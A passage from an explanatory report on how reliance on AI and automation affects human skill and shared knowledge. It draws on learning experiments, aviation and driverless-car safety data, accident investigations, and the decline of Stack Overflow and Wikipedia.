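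Learning from an AI summary instead of web pages seems to have a similar drawback. In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Melumad and Yun (2025) had people look up a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, with either a language model or a web search, and then write advice for somebody else. People who had used the model wrote shorter and more generic advice, even when the researchers gave both groups the same facts. The proposed explanation is that the model had already combined the information for them. The sample is large, but thin advice is only indirect evidence of shallow knowledge, and people may also put less effort into advice on a subject they looked up quickly.

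A smaller experiment by Stadler and colleagues in 2024 supports the explanation. According to Yao, students who researched a question with ChatGPT said they put about 35% less effort into understanding it than students who searched the web, and they produced lower-quality work. The experiment didn't test what the students could do later without the tool.

### How the harm depended on use

In Bastani's trial, the pupils whose AI gave hints did no worse in the exam than those who practised without AI. The researchers decided who got which version, so the difference in results between the versions can't come from keener pupils choosing the better tool. This is the best evidence that how people use AI matters, but the result is modest because the hints raised practice grades and not exam grades.

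The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked it to explain things still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. But only a handful of people used the assistant in some of these ways, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. An employer therefore can't assume that telling staff to ask more questions would close the gap.

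When people start using AI may also matter. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 upper-level students a sequence of four legal tasks, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the AI. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group had AI from the outset and the other only for the final edit. The abstract, reproduced in Centennial Man (2026), reports that students who had used AI to write a memo synthesising the legal materials did better on the next task, in which nobody had AI. The professors had expected them to understand the law less well. When everyone later used AI to revise their work, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse.

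Part of this gain may be a head start, because students who have just produced a better summary of the law are better placed to apply it an hour later, even if they have not become better at summarising. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, gives another explanation in its takeaways, that legal training teaches people to ask follow-up questions and challenge answers. If that explains the gain, the result may not extend to people without such training.

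The quality of the AI can also change how people use it. Yao cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. This fits Gan and Gan's model, in which a better checker gives people less reason to practise. So people who kept learning with a mediocre AI by asking it for explanations may stop asking when they get a good one, because asking takes effort and seems less necessary.

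Yao looked for the same split outside the laboratory, among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. He couldn't observe who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice from 2018 to 2025, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer rapid rounds of debugging. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed stronger signs of AI use gained slightly less in the site's skill ratings, by about 18 points, or 6% of the average gain. He saw no clear effect among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants who reached the main university contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards these signs scored somewhat better.

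Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI let through people who use it to practise and keep out those who use it to avoid practising. But the pattern he measures is ambiguous, because programmers who are improving without AI will also solve more problems at the first attempt, and that improvement could explain their good contest scores. He finds a weaker link among people who joined before AI tools existed, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

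### Experienced workers over months

The trial closest to ordinary skilled work involves patent lawyers. Its registry entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a plan in which junior and expert lawyers draft and criticise patent texts with and without AI, then do so again three months later. Raters who don't know which group a text came from grade its quality. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, gives the size as 133 lawyers at 11 firms.

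Drafting quality rose with the AI. When the researchers took it away, the senior lawyers who had used it still did better than the control group, by 0.45 standard deviations according to The Signal. That would move an average lawyer to about the 67th percentile. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but Yao reports that they scored either poorly or well more often than the control group did. The research team, led by the economist David Autor, takes this to mean that some juniors learned faster with AI and others used it in place of learning.

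The estimate for the seniors is imprecise. If the 133 lawyers were split evenly into four groups, juniors and seniors with and without AI, each group had about 33 people, and a simple comparison would put the true effect between roughly zero and 0.9. Three months of AI use did not obviously harm the experienced lawyers and may have helped them. But they had learned to draft before the AI existed, so the trial doesn't show whether a junior who drafts with AI from the first week will become a senior with the same skills.

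Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies to customer-service staff. During outages, staff who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from its suggestions. An unplanned outage is a good test because nobody has time to prepare. But chat speed doesn't measure the ability to solve hard problems, and these staff stayed in practice because they talked to customers all day, with or without the assistant.

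Chess has a longer record of people training with machines. Gaessler and Piezunka found in 2023 that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Yao points out that a chess computer replaces the opponent and leaves the player to do the thinking. Players also have to compete without it, so those who have only copied its moves soon discover that they haven't learned to play better.

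### What carries over to a control room

The findings on beginners apply fairly directly to trainee signallers and controllers. A trainee who practises with a tool that proposes the answer is in much the same position as Bastani's pupils, and an instructor who watches only the assisted work could be misled in the same way. Something similar has already happened in surgery. Yao describes 2019 research by Beane on surgical robots that gave the expert surgeon control of procedures in which trainees used to take part. The usual way of learning surgery stopped working, and only some trainees found another.

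There is less evidence about people who are already experts, and the experts studied worked in conditions less like an operator's. The doctors in Poland and Japan did about half of their procedures without AI, which is far more practice than an operator gets if the automation runs every shift. The reassuring results from Japan are therefore weak evidence about an operator who has not done the job by hand for two years. The patent lawyers also had time to think, whereas an operator may have to act within a minute of an alarm.

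If the Polish result is real and comes from habit, it may matter more in a control room than in a clinic. A doctor who notices after a few patients that the AI is no longer marking polyps can start searching properly again. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept that people relearn a faded skill much faster than they first learned it, but point out that someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to relearn. Their paper is theoretical, and they call the evidence for lasting loss "convergent rather than conclusive".

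The longest follow-up they cite is a 2020 study of drivers who use satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot found that people who had relied on it more had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their way unaided, and that heavier use went with a steeper decline over three years. But only 13 people were retested, and drivers whose spatial memory was getting worse for other reasons might have turned to navigation more often.

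None of these studies made experts take over a job without warning after a year or more of not doing it by hand. Researchers could test this in a simulator by randomly assigning operators to different amounts of unaided work and testing them at intervals. They would need about 63 operators in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a loss of half a standard deviation. That is more than many control rooms employ, so several railways or air traffic centres would have to run the trial together.

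## Accident rates and accident investigations

In some accidents, experts have to take over from a machine without warning. Aviation accident records go back to the 1950s, and the accident rates are the strongest evidence for automation. Much of the case against it comes from investigations of individual crashes.

### Four generations of airliner

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by cockpit technology. It gives each generation's fatal accident rate as a ten-year average.

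| Generation | In service from | What it added | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | early 1980s |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | late 2000s |
| 3 | 1980 | Screens, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces | 0.04 | 2025 |

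The rate falls by a factor of about 60 from top to bottom, but that drop is not all due to automation. The first two figures come from earlier decades, when flying was more dangerous for many reasons. Only generations 3 and 4 flew in the same years, and between them the rate falls by a factor of three to four.

Much else improved over the same period, and Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. In the 1980s, airlines began to train crews routinely to share work and question each other's decisions, and in the 1990s the industry turned its attention to hazards created by its own organisations. Engines also became far more reliable. Newer aircraft probably go more often to airlines that can afford good maintenance, and Airbus doesn't adjust for this. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, because its own aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights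 in 2025.

The breakdown by type of accident is more convincing evidence that technology made flying safer. Generation 4 introduced envelope protection, in which computers block commands that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply. The rate of fatal losses of control in flight, which it should prevent, is 91% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3. The rate of fatal accidents in which the aircraft leaves the runway is only 60% lower, and Airbus credits technology for part of that too. If better airlines and newer airframes explained everything, both rates should have fallen by similar amounts. Between generations 2 and 3, when map displays and terrain warnings arrived, the rate of accidents in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground fell by 87%.

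Envelope protection and terrain warnings catch pilots' mistakes without taking over the flying. The autopilot, which reduces how much pilots practise flying, is common to all four generations of aircraft. So the best statistics in favour of automation mostly concern systems that cause little skill loss.

Generation 4 aircraft had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the ten years to 2025. Assuming roughly 160 million flights, their true rate is very probably below 0.02 per million flights, compared with 0.06 for generation 3. The period does not include Air France 447, a generation 4 aircraft that stalled in 2009.

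Two of Airbus's choices also make generation 4 look safer. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so the less automated group's total includes two crashes in which flight-control software pushed the nose down. It also leaves out the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, because investigators have not yet settled the cause. On the same rough estimate, generation 4 had six or seven fatal accidents in the decade. Adding these three crashes would raise its rate to about 0.06, still less than half of generation 3's.

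Counts of fatal accidents in 2025 differ because each source covers a somewhat different set of aircraft and flights. Airbus counts three, as does Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), and both exclude the Air India crash. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports four, and IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, reports eight.

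ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, and the rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. Deaths rose from 296 to 387, and Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of them to the Air India crash. Neither change is strong evidence that flying became safer or more dangerous. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap as large as ten to four would occur by chance in roughly one pair of years in six. Comparisons between decades are more reliable. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate for large Western jets fell by 60% between the ten years to 2015 and the ten years to 2025.

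### Driverless cars

The best outside comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Operators of driverless cars had to report almost every scrape, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the data comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the accounts of 736 crashes on public roads and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

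Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because human drivers often don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

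The study could cover only Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can work out their crash rates. Cruise, for example, had 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data, but over an unknown distance. A company with poor results has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so Waymo's record may be better than the industry's.

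Waymo also publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries. For this figure, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported injury crashes, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and these were also 82% rarer.

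Waymo's human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles, accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with recent models, and Waymo still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. No one has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive. A city deciding whether to ban driverless taxis doesn't need that rate, because a ban would leave it with its current drivers rather than better ones.

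The results don't yet cover deaths or every type of road. Americans have roughly one fatal crash per 80 to 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would produce about three fatal crashes, too few for a comparison. Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Some faults don't affect a crash rate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it was examining a recall of 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo had changed the vehicles' software a year earlier because they were driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into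 whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

Human backup did not always prevent errors. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly behind a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

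### Five accidents

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described what followed in its 2012 final report. The airspeed readings became unreliable, so the autopilot disconnected and envelope protection stopped working. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Correct readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

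The BEA's finding on this accident was mainly about training, although people often cite it as the classic case of lost skill. The copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so they were closer to untrained than rusty. (Most of Casner's simulator pilots also followed a false airspeed reading.) Poor design made things worse. The stall warning cut out when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and came back when the copilot correctly lowered the nose. The blocked probes were a common-cause failure, since all three had the same design and flew through the same ice.

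On 6 July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too high on a clear day at San Francisco, where the radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the captain flying, who was still learning the 777, selected an autopilot mode that started a climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This combination stopped the automatic throttle from controlling the speed, and none of the pilots in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

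This case seems to be the strongest evidence of weak manual skills. The captain had nearly 10,000 flying hours but told investigators that he found a visual approach without the beam stressful. His airline encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible, so they got little practice at flying manually. The NTSB also blamed the complexity of the throttle and autopilot modes, and how Boeing and Asiana had explained them. A more skilled pilot would have noticed the speed falling, though better design would also have made the mistake less likely.

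On the snowy night of 6 January 1996, a Washington Metro train under automatic control slid through Shady Grove station on icy rails and hit an empty parked train. The moving train's operator died. Some weeks earlier, managers had ordered operators to leave driving and braking to the computer in all weather, because hard manual braking was wearing flat spots on the wheels. The NTSB blamed management, which hadn't understood the limits of the automatic system and had discouraged controllers from using their own judgement. It also criticised the practice of parking trains on the track where others arrived.

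The accident shows no sign that operators had lost their skills. They were used to driving by hand in bad weather and would probably have braked earlier, but managers had forbidden manual driving, so retraining would not have helped. Metro nonetheless kept automatic driving as its normal mode until the Fort Totten collision of 2009.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. According to Germany's accident investigators, one controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual collision warning from his screen and disabled the main telephone system, and the backup line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him.

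The Zurich controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The rules weren't clear enough about which instruction had priority. No one had lost a skill, but air traffic control depended on one overloaded man whose tools were missing. The onboard automation would very probably have prevented the collision if both crews had obeyed it.

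Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. Indonesia's investigators found that a repair shop had set that sensor wrongly on the Lion Air flight. The captain did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. He countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the copilot, who countered it less firmly.

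The Ethiopian crew did know about MCAS. They switched off the electric motor it used to move the trim, couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand at that speed, and switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the design, and the NTSB replied that their report should have said more about the crew's performance. Pilots who flew perfectly might have survived, but a safe design wouldn't have depended on perfect flying. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a single point of failure, and missing information and training made it worse.

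Only the Air France and Asiana cases involve weak flying skills. As in the simulator studies, no one had measured the same pilots' skills earlier, so neither case proves that those skills declined.

### The FAA's 2013 review

Five well-known accidents can't show how common each problem is. A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and researchers tried to find out for the FAA, and published its report in 2013. It reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports to a confidential safety database. It also used trained observers' notes from the cockpits of more than 9,000 ordinary flights. For the accidents and incidents, analysts read the investigation reports and recorded the contributing factors, often several for one event.

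According to the Associated Press, which saw a draft in 2011, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automated controls in more than 60% of the accidents and 30% of the major incidents. This is weaker evidence of skill loss than it sounds, because it combines pilots who handled the aircraft badly with pilots who made mistakes with the automated controls, and only the former might have forgotten how to fly. The group also chose events relevant to its subject, so the 60% doesn't apply to accidents in general. Even with a random sample of 26 accidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

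The review had no comparison group either. Pilots also made handling errors in older aircraft, which crashed far more often. Showing that automation made such errors more common would have required the number of errors per million flights in both older and automated aircraft.

The notes from ordinary flights are more informative, though they received much less press coverage. Crews dealt with some malfunction on about a fifth of the flights, nearly always without trouble. The group's first finding was that pilots frequently reduce risks in this way and that the aviation system relies on it.

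### Takeovers that nobody investigates

If a fifth of the world's roughly 35 million airliner flights a year involve a malfunction, crews handle malfunctions on about seven million flights. In 2025 there were between three and eight fatal accidents. The comparison gives an idea of how much accident reports leave out, but it isn't a success rate for emergencies, because most of the malfunctions are minor and crews may be unusually careful when an observer is sitting behind them.

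The crashes followed similar incidents that ended safely. The BEA studied more than a dozen other flights on which an A330 or a similar A340 lost its airspeed readings in cruise, and every crew kept control. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed the nose of the same aircraft down on another flight. That incident became publicly known only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit during the earlier flight, and the crew switched off the trim motor and flew on to Jakarta.

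When people successfully take over from automation, the event sometimes gets a full investigation, usually because someone was hurt. In October 2008, false data led the computers of a Qantas A330 to pitch its nose down twice over the Indian Ocean. The crew landed safely, but more than 100 people had been injured. Less than eight months later, the crew of Air France 447, flying the same type of aircraft, lost control after a different fault and crashed. Anyone who reads only the Air France report will underestimate what airline pilots can do.

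Accidents that automation prevented are even harder to find. If an A320 pilot pulls back too hard and the computers prevent a stall, the plane lands on time and the pilot may never mention it. These cases show up only in lower accident rates.

The bias sometimes works against critics of automation. Investigations also miss the pilot who flew a shaky approach by hand, avoided an accident and has used the autopilot ever since. If skills are fading while the automation becomes more reliable, pilots will need those skills less often, and the accident rate could keep falling for years. The rate would then be a poor measure of whether people could still take over if a machine failed everywhere at once.

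Boeing says it is now spending more on studying flights with safe or expected outcomes, to understand what works and why. To measure crews' skill, airlines would have to count how often crews took over from the automation and record the condition of the flight afterwards, as well as count crashes.

### Failures too rare to appear in the rates

Accident rates can also miss severe failures that have not happened yet. The 737 MAX began carrying passengers in May 2017, and its fatal accident rate was zero for the first 17 months. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated internally that the unrepaired fleet might have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened less than five months after the first.

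A failure that affects a whole fleet at once is harder still to estimate from past data. Suppose something of this kind happens once in 30 years on average. The chance of not seeing it in *t* years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-t/30}$$

Waymo has carried the public without drivers for about six years. The formula gives an 82% chance of a clean record over that time even if the risk exists, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the risk is absent. The hundreds of millions of miles driven add little evidence. The cars share their software and a single fault can affect them all on the same day, so adding cars doesn't make six years of driving count as more than six years for this kind of risk.

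The risk of a rare, large failure is a weak argument for giving up a machine that saves lives every year. If driverless cars prevented 100 deaths a year, a failure that happened once every 30 years would have to kill 3,000 people to cancel the benefit. Most failures of a driverless taxi fleet would strand passengers and block streets without killing anyone. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes support a narrower precaution: checking for systems that rely on a single input, and for faults shared by many machines, before they show up in the accident rate.

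Nobody can yet calculate a comparable rate for general-purpose AI. Airlines count flights and Waymo counts miles, but no public body records how often people rely on a language model for something important or how often that goes wrong. Airbus averages over ten years to get a stable figure, while developers replace their models within months, so a model would be out of use before it had built up such a record. The findings of accident investigations are easier to apply to AI. MCAS acted repeatedly on one false reading, and the first crew to crash did not know the system was on the aircraft. An AI agent with access to a company's controls could likewise act repeatedly on one corrupted data feed. But much office and engineering work, unlike an aircraft in a dive, can stop for an hour while someone finds the cause.

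## What usage records show about encyclopedias and question sites

Before language models, people relied on websites such as Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Both sites keep public records of their traffic and contributions. They belong in this report alongside railways and aircraft because so much other work relies on them. Engineers look up faults in control software on Stack Overflow, and search engines and language models draw heavily on Wikipedia. The two sites are also the obvious fallback when an AI answering service fails, but nobody has a duty to keep them going. People contribute because they came to look something up, and fewer will come if an AI has already given them the answer.

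### Stack Overflow

PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the number of new questions from Stack Overflow's own public database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026 programmers posted 1,442 questions, 99.3% fewer than in March 2014, the busiest month. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the actual drop is probably a little larger.

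Stack Overflow was already shrinking when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Newcomers had complained for years about hostile moderators, and the number of questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate, the site would have received about 800,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number.

Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites separates ChatGPT's effect from the older decline better than extrapolation does. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, compared it with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, where early ChatGPT was little help. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to these sites, and the gap was still widening when the study ended. The version published in 2024 put the fall at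 25% within six months. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22% fewer answers and 26% fewer questions with an accepted answer after ChatGPT's release, but it only compared before with after, so its figures include the older decline.

Not every site where people ask for help saw a large drop in questions. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities for factual questions with other Reddit communities. It ruled out a fall of more than 3.4% in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, though an earlier study had found a fall of 8.3% in Reddit's advice communities. Perhaps people kept asking on Reddit partly because they wanted to talk to other people.

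Optimists can point to evidence that the questions still asked on Stack Overflow have become harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI to grade 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Topics with many earlier questions for a model to learn from also lost share to rarer topics. This had not happened in a comparable period from 2019 to 2022.

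But these are shares of a steeply falling total. If they held across the whole site, programmers posted about 16,700 advanced questions a month in 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025. Most of the hard questions disappeared too, but later than the easy ones. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li that did find an increase in absolute numbers for one kind of question. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, while questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%. That gain can't have lasted, because by July 2026 the site received fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total.

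Newer users account for most of the early decline, while experienced contributors stayed, according to research summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). This kept the answers good for a while, but Stack Overflow now relies on veterans without training their successors, like Bainbridge's automated plants. Its archive of some 36 million answers remains available to anyone who loses their AI assistant, but will be less useful for software released next year.

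### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's records are harder to interpret because so many of its visitors are machines. Pew Research Center puts page views by bots at more than 88 billion in 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reports in *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (November 2026) that human readership is falling, particularly among people arriving from search engines, but declines to give a percentage. The foundation improved its bot detection in June 2026, but it can't recount traffic more than 90 days old because it deletes detailed logs to protect readers' privacy.

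The last official figure, from October 2025, showed recent human page views on Wikipedia about 8% below the same months of 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation calculated this after finding that much of a surge in May and June, mostly from Brazil, came from bots built to look human. Longer comparisons are less reliable. Deutschlandfunk's *Wikipedia* cites 5.1 billion visits in May 2022 and 3.8 billion in May 2025, but the Foundation changed how it detects bots between those dates, so some of the lost visits may have come from bots.

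One study, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), avoids most of this problem by comparing about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German. In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, which are summaries placed above the search results. Germany and France did not get them by default until 2025. After the American launch, average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article, or 84.3% of the earlier level. The German versions, which had no summaries, kept 89.2%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.945, so the summaries reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5.5%. The comparison with French gave 4.8%. The English figures alone show a fall of 15.7%, nearly three times the estimate from the German comparison.

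The effect on Americans was probably larger, since they account for only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the referral measure behind the estimate.

Evidence on ChatGPT's own effect is weaker. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found 8% more visitors to English Wikipedia after the launch, but visitor numbers generally rose more in languages where ChatGPT was unavailable, so the chatbot may have held growth back. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles, but its result for edits was inconclusive.

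Wikipedia's future depends more on its editors than on its readers, but there is less evidence about them. Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the number of active editors kept falling in 2025 and that new account registrations dropped steeply, but gives no numbers. English Wikipedia's editor count peaked in 2007, so AI can't be the whole explanation. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that edits to the pages where volunteers work out policy fell by 22%, relative to edits to articles, when ChatGPT came out. The drop was sudden, with no later trend, which is odd if ChatGPT caused it, because hardly anyone had felt its influence in the first month and that influence has grown ever since.

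### Visits to publishers

The best evidence about search summaries comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Early in the year, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension silently removed the AI Overviews. Both groups were searching in the same weeks, so an older decline can't explain any difference between them.

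On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, against 0.61 for those who didn't, a reduction of 38%. Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches, so websites lost roughly one visit for every ten searches. In an article on their revised results, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. They found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited, although Google has claimed that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. People who saw the summaries also didn't rate their searches as any easier or better.

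Observational data are consistent with this. In the American panel behind *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked a result on 8% of pages with an AI Overview and 15% of pages without one. They clicked a source link in the Overview on 1% of the pages that had one. Some of the difference between 8% and 15% may reflect the kinds of questions that trigger an Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a trade survey in which the median premium publisher's Google referrals fell 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025, though the decline could also have had other causes.

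### From fewer visits to poorer sources

A reader who stops at the search summary never sees the article's edit button. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's fear that fewer visits will mean "fewer volunteers" and fewer donors. New events and new software then go undescribed, or one person describes them and nobody checks. People who still visit the site get worse answers, and so do people who use AI, because later models train on this thinner record and search summaries draw on it.

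The evidence gets weaker with each step in that chain. Agarwal and Sen's experiment establishes the loss of visits. Stack Overflow's decline shows that contributions can dwindle, but the people who left had found somewhere quicker to ask, which is different from reading a summary and never visiting the site. For Wikipedia, the step from lost readers to lost editors is plausible but hasn't been measured well, and the damage to later models is still mostly theoretical.

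Some human knowledge may be moving into AI models rather than disappearing. According to *Global Trends 2026*, companies now pay experts in medicine, science and law to train these models. The public still gets the experts' knowledge through the models, but readers can't inspect or correct it, or fall back on it if the company's service goes down.

### Models of knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson proposed a model of this process in 2024. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. In the model, people can pay full price to draw on the whole range of knowledge or use a cheaper AI that returns only the common middle, and they learn from experience what the rare knowledge is worth. When the AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as they would with no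 discount. People prevent the collapse if they recognise the value of rare knowledge soon enough and go looking for it. The result depends on the assumption that AI leaves out unusual material. An AI that searches obscure archives might instead help people find more of it.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, trace the problem to people's incentive to learn. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn gain both, and they add a little of what they learn to the community's general knowledge. AI advice about their situation saves them that effort, so each person is better off taking it, but then nobody replenishes the general knowledge.

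A stripped-down example with made-up numbers shows how this can tip over. Let *K* be the stock of general knowledge and *a* the accuracy of the AI's advice, both between 0 and 1. Suppose effort is worth *K*(1 − *a*) to a person and costs them 0.2. People then make the effort only if

$$K > \frac{0.2}{1-a}$$

The stock recovers to 1 if they do and dwindles to 0 otherwise. With an accuracy of 0.5, knowledge recovers from any shock that leaves *K* above 0.4. With an accuracy of 0.7, the shock must leave *K* above 0.67. Beyond 0.8, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

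Acemoglu and colleagues' full model behaves like the example, in which everyone gives up at once, when effort is "sufficiently elastic", meaning that people cut back sharply when learning benefits them less. If enough people go on learning because they enjoy it or their job demands it, the stock of knowledge never runs out. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model. Deliberately making the AI less accurate helps only if its accuracy is above the best long-run level, because more accurate advice also improves people's decisions today. The MIT Stone Center summarises the recommended policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy at the best long-run level. It is hard to imagine a government ordering medical advice to be worse than it could be, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls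 the remedy politically infeasible.

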